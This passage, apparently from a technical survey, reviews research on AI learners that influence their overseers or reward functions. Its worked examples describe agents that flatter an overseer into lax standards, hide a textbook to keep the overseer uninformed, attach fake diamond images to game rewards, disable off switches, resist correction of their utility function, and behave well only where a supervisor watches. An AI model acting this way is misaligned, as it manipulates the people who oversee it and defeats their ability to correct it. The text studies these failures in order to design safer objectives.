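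The two objectives differ on the single flattering answer. It adds 0.4 to the natural-shifts loss, whereas the constrained objective excludes it because the answer changes the overseer. This restriction makes the constrained objective so cautious that inaction is its only optimal policy in most of the examples Carroll and colleagues examine. Under the natural-shifts objective, the learner would still make Derek a poet, since he would have kept that ambition if left alone.

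### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

The discussion so far has taken the counterfactual standards as known. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that learns its reward function while acting on what it has learned. It describes a learning process ρ by the probability $P(R\mid h,\rho)$ that ρ assigns to each reward function R after a complete history h.

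Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The banker's reward function is easier to satisfy, paying 10 compared with 1 for the doctor's. Whether the child is learning or choosing depends on what the parents would say:

- If the parents are certain to agree, the child finds out a fact by asking either of them.
- If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, both choices give a 50% chance of "banker", but when the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the goal.
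- If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child simply picks a goal by picking a parent.

The third process is riggable. To define this, let $e_\rho(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)R$ be the average reward function after history h, and let ξ be the prior over possible environments. A process is unriggable if, from every partial history $h_m$, the expectation

$$\sum_h P(h\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h)$$

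is the same for every policy π. The agent may learn more or less, but it can't push the average result in a chosen direction.

The first process meets a stronger condition. It is uninfluenceable, which means that there is a rule η, giving probabilities of reward functions in each environment μ, such that

$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi)$$

The environment determines the reward function, or at least the probability of each possible reward function, and the history is only evidence about which environment the agent is in.

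The second process satisfies the first condition but not the second. A chess example shows why this matters. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is supposed to win for its own side. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward function is still 50% likely, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

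Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Their main theorem is a partial converse, which states that for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one over a larger set of environments, with the same observation probabilities and the same average reward function after every history. The two processes therefore have the same optimal behaviour.

This equivalence limits the reassurance the stronger condition provides. In the chess example, it implies that some uninfluenceable process also makes losing on purpose optimal. An uninfluenceable process rules out steering, but a designer still has to make sure the right facts determine the reward.

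A riggable process can also lead the agent to sacrifice reward. Suppose that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both the banker and the doctor reward functions. Asking her is then worse under each function, but the child in the third case still does so because it yields 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father yields 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when, under some relabelling of its reward functions, the best policy loses reward in this way with certainty and under every reward function the agent might learn.

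Rescoring the running example by the overseer's final standard is also riggable, because the learner's first output can determine whether that standard is lax, informed or hostile.

Their proposed repair uses a default policy π, which has the same role as the safe policy:

$$P(R\mid\eta_\pi,\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h,\rho)$$

Defining the reward by what would have happened if nobody had switched the agent on makes any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function someone will write on paper and put in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write its own. It gains nothing by doing this if it is told instead to maximise what someone would have written if nobody had switched it on, because its own note is no evidence of what that person would have written.

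The repair was tested in a small gridworld version of the parents example. The default policy goes straight to the mother, so her answer defines the correct goal. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward.

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its reward under the correct goal | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother to hear an answer it can already predict | 9.5 | 9.9 |
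| Both "doctor" | Avoids both parents and takes the banker's money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the ordinary agent can predict the answer but avoids asking, because the banker's reward function keeps half the weight until the agent asks. A learner could similarly avoid topics on which it expects the overseer to correct it.

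Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a serious practical drawback. If people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to decide a great deal in advance.

### Treating ratings as evidence

Another way to make learning uninfluenceable is to assume that a fixed intended standard, θ*, exists and treat the overseer's ratings as evidence about it. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. After observing user data D, the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

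$$P(\theta^*\mid D)\propto P(\theta^*)\prod_t P(D_{t+1}\mid\theta^*,s_t,a_t)$$

The last factor is the likelihood, the probability of each rating if θ* is the intended standard. Because it depends on the learner's action, it can in principle discount a rating the learner obtained through flattery.

Suppose the learner initially considers S and L equally likely to be the intended standard, and the overseer then approves three flattering answers. A simple likelihood might give each approval a probability of 0.9 if L is intended and 0.1 if S is intended. The three approvals then make the learner 99.9% confident in L. A second likelihood might account for the fact that an overseer who has been won over approves of flattery 90% of the time whichever standard is intended. With this likelihood, the same approvals leave the probability of L at 50%.

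The designer has to specify the likelihood. More ratings cannot show which likelihood is right, because nobody observes the intended standard or the rewards it would give. One common proposal models users as approximately rational, choosing better options more often, but that does not describe ratings the learner has tampered with. A likelihood can also discount ratings too heavily. If it counts every change of mind after an explanation as manipulation, the learner will ignore an overseer who has really understood something.

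The counterfactual reward function avoids this specification problem. The agent has to predict how people would have updated the reward function under the safe policy. It can learn to do this from experience if the updating process works the same way in the actual and counterfactual worlds, but it still has to predict events that did not occur.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the counterfactual approach to any part of the world that an agent should not use as a means to an end. They call such a part delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, as a user's political beliefs might be. They call everything else the robust state.

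Their objective counts the effects of an action on the total reward, except for those that pass through the delicate state. To score an action a at a given moment, a designer would:

1. Choose a default action, $\bar a$, and predict how the delicate state Z would develop after it.
2. Simulate the consequences of a for the rest of the world, with Z held to the values predicted in step 1.
3. Add up the rewards in that simulation.

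The result, $\mathcal U_{\pi,\mathbf Z_{\bar a},a}$, differs from the path-specific effect only by a term that does not depend on $a$. It also handles the user who asks easier questions after her standards fall. The simulation replaces her state everywhere, so her lowered standards affect neither the scores nor the later questions.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to supply values for the delicate state. The designer can simulate a trusted policy, use a rule for how the state tends to evolve, or hold the state at its current value. The first corresponds to a counterfactual reward function and the third to a frozen preference model.

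These baselines start from the current state at each decision, whereas the safe policy in $C_T$ acts from round 1. In one example, a person blocks a short path to an ice cream. The ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path for a reward of 10, while the path-specific agent takes the long way round for a reward of 1. But if the path-specific agent pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short path.

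Farquhar and colleagues consider this adaptability desirable in many cases, but it is less reassuring with an overseer. If a learner flatters by accident in round 1, the path-specific objective takes the lax overseer as given from round 2, and flattery scores best from then on. In the variant example, the learner's counterfactual regret is 56, the same as if it had intended to flatter from the start.

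As in Derek's case, removing the incentive to influence someone does not remove the influence. The method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not meant to manipulate it are unlikely to damage it. The overseer in the running example is very unstable in this sense.

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific scoring on a simulated recommender system with 10 types of user and 10 types of article, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. The scoring slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained even when recommendations were random, and accurate recommendations increased it because they showed users the same topics more often.

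### Estimating the counterfactual overseer

Experiments alone cannot identify path-specific effects, except those within a single time step, so a designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. The regret $C_T$ is easier to identify in one respect, since it requires only the scores that an uninfluenced overseer would give, but the real overseer may no longer be able to provide them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to obtain some uninfluenced scores. Their counterfactual oracle predicts a measurable quantity F, such as a share price. Occasionally, at random, an erasure event E hides its answer o from everyone, and an automatic system later compares the answer with the truth. The oracle's reward is

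$$R=I_E\,S(F,o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule that rewards accurate predictions on average. When people do read the answer, the reward is 0. The best answer is therefore $\mathbb E[F\mid E]$, the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer, and the oracle gains nothing from a self-fulfilling prophecy.

In one experiment, a small neural network learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. This is the intended result, because the network is meant to predict what a company would earn if its prediction stayed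 hidden.

A developer could apply this to an overseer by withholding a random 2% of outputs from her, having her answer those questions unaided, and automatically scoring the withheld outputs against her answers. With 10,000 outputs, about 200 would be scored this way. The standard deviation of a loss between 0 and 1 is at most 0.5, so if the scores are independent, the standard error of their average is at most 0.5/√200, or about 0.035.

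That estimate is precise but can be badly wrong. Suppose the learner flatters in every round of the original running example. The overseer has a 98% chance of seeing the first output, and seeing it makes her lax before she helps to score any of the others. The withheld outputs then have an average loss close to 0, whereas an uninfluenced overseer would have given them 0.6. The error is 17 times the maximum standard error. Withholding an output prevents it from affecting its own score, but the outputs the overseer has already read can still affect that score.

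Armstrong and O'Rourke identify a related problem with using several oracles. If one oracle's answer is hidden and people ask a second oracle the same question, the first may predict a world in which people read the second's answer. Similarly, if a developer replaces each withheld output with one from another copy of the learner, the learner still influences the overseer.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures occur only in the model the oracle uses for planning, so users receive every answer. However, the result then depends on how well the model predicts a world without those answers.

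Using raters who have never seen the learner's outputs would address the problem of earlier exposure more directly. A developer could randomly assign some raters to work with the safe policy from the beginning, then ask each to score one of the learner's outputs and leave the study. With 200 such raters, the maximum standard error is again 0.035, and the scores are more likely to be independent. If 10 raters scored 20 outputs each instead, and scores by the same rater had a correlation of 0.3, the maximum standard error would be about 0.09.

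Newly recruited raters cannot fully replace an overseer the learner did not influence. In the variant example, someone who joins in round 60 may still hold standard S, because she has not had the 40 rounds in which an undisturbed overseer would learn. Using new recruits throughout would recreate a frozen overseer. Raters who work alongside the safe policy provide only an average for people like the overseer, which may differ from the standard the overseer would have reached. The learner may also influence these raters indirectly if many other people use it.

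Calculating regret also requires scores for the alternatives. In the variant, explanation and honesty differ by only 0.04 per round, while the standard error of that difference could be up to 0.05 with 200 independent scores for each. Flattery is 0.56 worse than explanation per round, a difference that would be easy to detect with the same number of scores.

### Simulated users of recommender systems

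In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate counterfactual preferences from records of users' clicks. Ideally, a user's preferences would count as developing naturally if they developed as they would if the user could see and process all available content. As an approximation, they used the preferences that would develop under a recommender that chose content at random.

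The experiments used simulated users, whose true preferences could be observed. Users were more predictable in some regions of the preference space, which gave a recommender an incentive to shift their preferences toward those regions. The table shows the total engagement value of each recommender's choices (higher is better), judged by three sets of preferences: those users actually developed, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations.

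| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty scores best when judged by users' actual preferences, but worst when judged by the preferences they would have developed naturally. The penalty gave the three measures equal weight during training, so the penalised recommender's higher sum partly reflects what it was trained to maximise. The penalty also reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by nearly 30%.

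These figures use the true model of the users, which a company would not have. When the researchers instead trained a model on 7,500 histories of 10 interactions each, it still ranked the penalised long-horizon recommender above the unpenalised one. But its largest errors were overestimates for the more manipulative, unpenalised system. When the recommenders were trained against the learned model, it estimated the unpenalised one's natural-preference value at 1.48, when the true value was −1.83, and the penalised one's at 4.41, when the true value was 4.43.

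One likely reason is that training selected for behaviour that the model scored too highly, as it does with frozen judges. The simulated users were also simpler than real ones, and the researchers had designed the setting so that manipulation would be rewarded.

### Which policy is safe?

A random recommender also influences people, and users' preferences drifted under it in these simulations. The choice of safe policy can change the result completely. The next table gives the counterfactual regret of each constant learner in the variant example when the designer uses H, E, F or D as the safe policy.

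| Learner's output | Safe policy H | Safe policy E | Safe policy F | Safe policy D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H (honest) | 4 | 19.6 | 49.1 | 0 |
| E (explaining) | 0 | 0 | 59.2 | 0.2 |
| F (flattering) | 56 | 79.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| D (antagonising) | 68 | 79.7 | 89.4 | 0.7 |

When the learner and the safe policy are the same, the regret is external regret. A developer who uses an existing product as the safe policy, because it is familiar and nobody has complained, may therefore end up measuring external regret (the third column). If that product already flatters its users, a new system that also flatters them has zero regret.

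Choosing the policy with the least influence still depends on the designer's judgment, because Carroll and colleagues measure influence against inaction, which the designer must first define. Inaction could mean switching the system off, but this may leave the overseer with less experience of the subject and a less considered standard.

Doing nothing can also be the wrong choice. In the rocks-and-diamonds example, the safe policy has to visit the user, because if it stood still, the user would never correct the reward function and the agent would collect rocks. In the parents example, the mother's answer is correct only because of the default policy. If the default were to visit the father, the ordinary agent that asks him first would have made no mistake.

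Even with a well-chosen safe policy, this method gives no credit for improvements to the overseer that only the learner could bring about. In the original running example, where nobody else corrects the overseer, the explaining learner still has a regret of 20, as it did under the frozen standard. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation, noting that an agent with a counterfactual reward function may ignore a real correction from its user if the user would not have made it under the safe policy.

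A designer could use a trusted human teacher as the safe policy, so that the counterfactual overseer learns whatever the teacher would have explained. In the example, this gives the regrets in the second column, which are zero for explanation and 79.4 for flattery. As with freezing the informed standard, the designer has to decide in advance which changes count as learning, and the counterfactual overseer still cannot learn anything the teacher does not know.

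## Optimising the current reward function

A counterfactual overseer is hard to construct because someone has to predict standards that never came about. The overseer's current standard is at least available. An agent can plan by using only that standard to score everything it expects to happen later, even if it expects the standard to change.

### One standard for the whole plan

Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. When an ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses an action at time k, it maximises the first sum below, in which each later state is scored by the reward function at that later time. A current-reward agent maximises the second sum.

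$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The only change is to a subscript. The later reward functions no longer appear in the sum, and the agent can't influence $\Theta_k$ because it already exists when the agent acts.

In the running example, the agent in round k minimises $\sum_{t\ge k}\ell_{\theta_k}(a_t)$. In round 1 the standard is S. Judged by S, flattery incurs 0.4 more loss than honesty and explanation incurs 0.2 more, and neither reduces later losses. The change of objective therefore removes the agent's reasons both to flatter and to teach. The agent gives honest answers in all 100 rounds, and the overseer's mistake remains.

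A frozen overseer would keep S forever, but a current-reward agent adopts each new standard when it takes effect. This resembles periodic refreezing, under which a learner could gain by flattering the overseer just before an update. That learner minimised its total score across updates, whereas a current-reward agent ignores scores under later standards when it plans.

The agent needs a model that predicts future states and a copy of the standard that it can apply to imagined outcomes. A reward function written in code can serve as that copy. A human overseer cannot rate thousands of imagined conversations, so in practice the copy would be a reward model, which the agent could exploit as it could any frozen judge.

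### From Gödel machines to reward tampering

According to Everitt and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem, in his 2007 work on Gödel machines. A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function, once it proves that the rewrite is beneficial. Schmidhuber's solution was to have the machine evaluate simulated futures with its current reward function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) quotes his later statement that a rewrite must be "useful according to the present utility function", and proves a similar result for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues also trace the method to two 2011 papers, one by Daniel Dewey and one by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring.

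Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compared three kinds of agent that can change their own utility function, which is the standard by which they judge outcomes:

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in force at the time | Present or future | Seeks it |
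| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will then have | Avoids harmful changes |

In their example, a chess program discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent makes the replacement, since no other policy can have a higher value. A realistic agent refuses, because its later self would play chess badly and lost games have low utility under its present utility function.

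The paper proves that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy modifies itself only in ways that are harmless according to its initial utility function, no matter how it breaks ties. *Model-based Utility Functions* had shown only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues favoured the realistic agent, but they noted that it would resist its designers if they tried to correct a wrongly specified utility function. It might also switch off its value learning or stop exploring. Resistance to correction becomes a serious objection when the learner's standard comes from an overseer.

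### Anticipating or ignoring the next standard

A current-reward agent can be time-inconsistent, meaning that it makes a plan and later abandons it. On the grid with rocks and diamonds, for example, it may push rocks into the goal area for several steps, then push them out again to make room for diamonds after a user corrects its reward function.

Everitt and colleagues call an agent that anticipates this inconsistency TI-considering, where TI stands for time-inconsistency. It corresponds to the realistic agent of 2016. The agent plans backwards from the last step. For each possible state and reward function at that step, it works out which action its later self would choose. It then moves back one step at a time. At each step, it predicts later choices using the later reward functions, but scores their results using the reward function of the step it is considering. If a new reward function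 would lead its later self to act differently, the agent has a reason to prevent the change. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI agents would try to preserve their goals for this reason.

The other type, called TI-ignoring, plans as though it will keep optimising its present standard, even though it will later optimise whatever standard it then has. A change of standard therefore makes no difference to the outcomes the agent predicts.

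The difference shows in the variant of the running example where an undisturbed overseer adopts the informed standard, I, from round 41. Suppose the learner could prevent this without incurring extra loss, for instance by hiding the overseer's textbook. The table gives the loss each planner expects in rounds 41 to 100 when it considers hiding the book.

| Planner | Overseer learns | Learner hides the book | Gain from hiding it |
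|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipating | 60 × 0.4 = 24 | 60 × 0.2 = 12 | 12 |
| Ignoring | 60 × 0.2 = 12 | 60 × 0.2 = 12 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 60 × 0.1 = 6 | 60 × 0.2 = 12 | −6 |

The anticipating agent knows that its later self would explain the point to an informed overseer. By its present standard, S, each explanation is 0.2 worse than an honest answer, so it would accept up to 12 in extra loss to keep the overseer uninformed. The ignoring agent expects to give honest answers whether or not the overseer is informed. An ordinary planner would rather have the overseer learn, because an informed overseer gives explanations a loss of only 0.1, but it would prefer a lax overseer to either an informed or an uninformed one.

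If the learner has no textbook to hide, it might instead antagonise the overseer to keep its own behaviour the same. The hostile standard gives every output a loss of 1, so the overseer would be useless and the later self would have no reason to explain. If the later self broke the tie in favour of honesty, one antagonising answer followed by 99 honest ones would have a total loss of 20.7 under S, compared with 32 if the overseer learned.

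In the variant, the ignoring agent gives honest answers for 40 rounds and explanations for 60, for a total loss of 14. This policy is also the best one under the natural-shifts objective, and the agent reaches it without predicting what an undisturbed overseer would have thought.

The ignoring agent's indifference to the standard is also a drawback, because the agent may hide the book by accident if it loses nothing by doing so. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove the equivalent result for the ignorant agent, which might damage its own circuits because its calculations assign no loss to the damage. Everitt and colleagues therefore don't recommend either type for every purpose. The choice depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or that the user can change it.

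### Three assumptions

Everitt and colleagues rely here on the same three assumptions as for counterfactual reward functions, but only the anticipating agent needs all of them:

| Assumption | Meaning | Anticipating agent | Ignoring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | The standard affects the world only through the agent's actions | Needed | Needed |
| State-based | The standard judges states of the world, and attaches no value to later standards | Needed | Needed |
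| Uninformative | The standard carries no information about how the world will develop | Needed | Not needed |

Under all three conditions, an anticipating agent can have no reason to influence the standard except to preserve it. Under the first two, an ignoring agent has no reason to influence it. The ignoring agent doesn't need the third condition because it plans as though its later selves would never see the later standards. Without that condition, an anticipating agent might provoke a change of standard just to learn something from the user's reaction.

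Privacy is plausible for a reward function in a computer's memory, although even there an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. It is much less plausible for a human overseer, such as the user who asks easier questions once her standards have fallen. If honest answers to those questions each have a loss of 0.1 under S, one flattering answer followed by 99 honest ones would have a total loss of 0.6 + 9.9 = 10.5, about half the loss of 20 from constant honesty. An ignoring agent would therefore flatter her in round 1, expecting to be honest afterwards. But the lax standard would be in force by round 2, so the agent would continue to flatter her.

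Privacy also fails for Derek, whose assistant can motivate him to become a poet. His motives are part of his standard and also determine whether he writes poetry, so an ignoring agent that serves his present ambition has a reason to change his motives.

A human standard may also not be state-based. For example, someone who wishes she enjoyed opera already wants her later preferences to change, so an agent that serves her present standard has a reason to bring about that change.

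### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the two types on their grid, where the reward at each step is

$$R_t=\Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\times(\text{diamonds in goal area})+\Theta_{\text{rock},t}\times(\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Each parameter is either 1 or −1. Initially the rock parameter is 1 and the diamond parameter is −1, and the user sets them the other way round if the agent steps on her tile. Two other tiles let the agent reverse each parameter itself. The designer doesn't want the agent to use those tiles or walk around the user.

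An optimal agent of each type behaves as follows:

- The ordinary agent sets both parameters to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds. One of each in the goal area is then worth 2, whereas under the initial parameters they cancel out.
- The anticipating agent avoids both the user and the parameter tiles, and collects rocks. By its present standard, a later self that collected diamonds would be doing harm.
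- The ignoring agent leaves the parameter tiles alone and makes no attempt to avoid the user, who corrects it, so it collects diamonds.

The ignoring agent succeeds partly because the user stands next to its starting point, so it meets her while collecting rocks. It has no reason to look for her, and if she stood in a far corner it could collect rocks indefinitely. An agent that treated her corrections as evidence of the intended standard would go to her first. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, so that the agent plans for corrections but ignores any change to how it learns from them.

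Neither type has a reason to avoid giving its current reward function misleading observations. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby tiles and can attach fake pictures of diamonds to its view. The reward function counts the diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area, so the most rewarding plan is to cover all four tiles with fakes and walk there. Scoring later states with the current reward function does not prevent this. One proposed remedy is to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of raw observations, but this works only if the function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

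### Regret under the standard in force

Current-reward optimisation tells an agent how to choose an action. It might seem to suggest a matching measure of regret, in which each output is compared with the best output under the standard of its own round:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\ell_{\theta_t}(a_t)-\min_{a\in A}\ell_{\theta_t}(a)\Big]$$

Unlike external regret, this measure lets the comparator change its output every round, so it can never be negative. The table shows the result over 100 rounds, first for the original running example and then for the variant where the overseer can learn independently.

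| Output in every round | Original example | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| H (honest) | 0 | 12 |
| E (explaining) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| F (flattering) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D (antagonising) | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In the original example, the order of the regrets looks reasonable and matches the initial overseer's ranking of the outputs. But the regrets are tiny, even for a completed manipulation. Flattery has a regret of 0.4 in round 1, and from round 2 it is the best output for the lax overseer it has produced, so its total regret would still be 0.4 after a million rounds. In the variant, the honest learner keeps giving plain answers to an overseer who has come to prefer explanations, so its regret is 30 times as large as the flatterer's.

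A learner that flatters once and then returns to honesty does worst, with a regret of 0.4 + 99 × 0.5 = 49.9.

The measure has no fixed comparator, because the best output in each round depends on the standard, which depends on what the learner did before. Over 100 rounds of the original example, the benchmark's total loss is 20 if the learner is honest, 0.2 if it flatters the overseer and 99.2 if it antagonises the overseer. As with external regret, a learner can lower its regret by influencing the overseer in ways that raise the benchmark's loss.

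The measure also does not show whether a learner preserved a standard by interfering with the overseer. In the variant, regret is 0 both for an anticipating agent that hides the textbook and gives 100 honest answers and for the ignoring agent that lets the overseer learn. An evaluator needs some other comparison to distinguish them, such as with the standards the overseer would have formed without interference.

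Planning with the current standard also does not undo a change that has already happened. Like an agent with a path-specific objective, an ignoring agent that flatters once by accident will keep flattering. An anticipating agent in the same position would also protect the lax standard. By that standard, an explanation is 0.6 worse than flattery, so the agent would gain 0.6 per remaining round by keeping away anyone who might correct the overseer.

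### Which learning algorithms ignore interference

Most learning systems don't contain an explicit plan, so whether they anticipate or ignore a change depends on how they update. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied a related question, in which a supervisor or a fault may replace the action that an agent's policy selects. They compared four algorithms:

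- Q-learning values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best next action, even if a supervisor would prevent that next action.
- Virtual Sarsa uses the next action that its own policy would choose.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that actually takes place.
- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward.

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa provably converge to the policy that would be best without interference, if they keep trying every action in every state. Empirical Sarsa, when it converges, accounts for interference with later actions but not with the present one. Evolution strategies optimise total reward, so they account for both kinds of interference.

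In one experiment, the agent chose between a simulated task and a real one. Completing the simulated task earned a reward of 0, and exploiting a flaw in it earned 1. For the real task, the rewards were 2 and 3. If the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first checked what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor stopped the agent, which then received a reward of −3.

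| Algorithm | Task chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Reward in chosen task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploit | Exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Complete | Exploit | 3 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Empirical Sarsa learned to avoid the supervised task, and evolution strategies learned to behave well only where the supervisor was looking. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earned the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable because their agents repeatedly get caught, which makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

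In two further tests, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left an off switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable it. But Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa also drank whisky that gave a small reward and made their later movements erratic, while the other two avoided the whisky. Algorithms that ignore a supervisor's intervention also ignore damage to themselves, for the same reason.

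Virtual Sarsa ignores interference even though it is on-policy, like Sarsa. The division between on-policy algorithms and off-policy ones such as Q-learning, which learn about a policy other than the one they follow, therefore does not predict which algorithms ignore interference. Earlier researchers had suspected that it did.

Everitt and colleagues take these results to suggest that some versions of Sarsa may naturally anticipate changes to the reward function and that Q-learning may naturally ignore them. This is an analogy, because the experiments changed actions and left the reward function fixed. A Q-learner that trains on the rewards it receives is still scored by each later standard, so if it can tell which standard is in force, it can learn that flattery leads to better rewards. To make it ignore changes to the standard, developers would have to recompute the rewards with the current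 standard.

### Selection between runs

Developers usually train several systems, compare the results and keep the best. The process as a whole therefore resembles an evolution strategy, even if each learner ignores its effect on the future.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether such selection restores an incentive that the individual learners lack. They used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate, and every T steps replaces the weakest 20% with copies of learners from the strongest 20%.

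In their main test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1. The learners used REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely, and gave future rewards no weight. They should therefore always defect, although constant defection earns −½ per round and constant cooperation earns 0. The learners almost never learned to cooperate without selection, but often did with population-based training. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, and the effect required a large enough population and short intervals between selection steps.

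The effect appeared even at T = 1, when selection was based on only one reward. A learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated in the previous round, so it benefits from its own earlier choice. A new defector earns ½ once, but if it continues to defect it earns −½, falls behind the steady cooperators and is overwritten. Selection can thus favour investment in the future without adding up rewards over time. When a second REINFORCE learner replaced population-based training and optimised total reward over each interval, cooperation emerged only for T above 1, so optimising over a longer horizon can also restore the incentive.

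A supervised learning test had the same structure. The learner predicted two random numbers, each with a mean of 0, and predicting above 0.5 for one of them removed the randomness from the other in the next round. The best prediction for the present round was 0 for both. Learners learned to make this prediction under ordinary training, but under population-based training they often predicted above 0.5, which was less accurate in the present round but made the next round easier to predict.

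Some learners failed without any selection. Q-learning that gave no weight to future rewards mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, because its current action was correlated with a previous action it could not see. This happened only when it started with one artificial memory of defection and an initial state of cooperation; otherwise, it always learned to defect. The result is compatible with the guarantee Langlois and Everitt proved, which assumes that the learner can see the state, but it means that choosing Q-learning does not by itself ensure that a system ignores its influence.

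All these learners were short-sighted, and none planned with a current reward function. The same reasoning nevertheless applies to an ignoring agent in the running example if developers select runs by the scores they received. Suppose 20 such agents each work with a separate overseer, and each has a 5% chance of flattering by accident in round 1. The chance that at least one does is 64%. That agent then flatters in every later round and finishes with a total loss of 0.6, compared with 20 for an honest agent, so the developers select it. They would also select it if they looked only at the last round, where its loss is 0 and the honest agent's is 0.2. The developers therefore end up with an agent that made its overseer lax, even though no agent had a reason to do so.

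Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated news recommender much like the one Farquhar and colleagues used. They designed the simulation so that recommendations changed users' interests, and users who liked their recommendations visited more often. Over 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, selecting for accuracy every 10 steps raised accuracy sooner but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Compared with unselected recommenders of equal accuracy, selected ones had caused larger changes when accuracy was above 60% and smaller changes when it was below.

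Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy, context swapping, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that the benefit of a learner's investment goes to its successor. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to near the level without selection, although cooperation was still as high as 20% with 10 learners and T = 1. In the recommender, it did not noticeably reduce the changes in users under selection. They think the method is unsuitable there because the user populations diverge and may then need different recommendations. The same problem would arise with overseers who have adopted different standards, and rotating learners among them would also not make a flattered overseer any stricter.

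## Decoupled approval

Unlike the repairs described so far, which choose the standard for scoring the learner's outputs, decoupled approval changes which output is scored. In each round the learner produces one output and receives feedback on another, so an output that distorts the feedback doesn't benefit from the distortion. This works only if the distortion is limited, because a learner whose feedback could be wrong in any respect cannot find out what its designers want.

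### When any feedback may be false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, make this limit precise. They give every state s a true reward $\dot R(s)$, which expresses what the designers want, and a corruption function $C_s$, which turns it into the reward the learner observes:

$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

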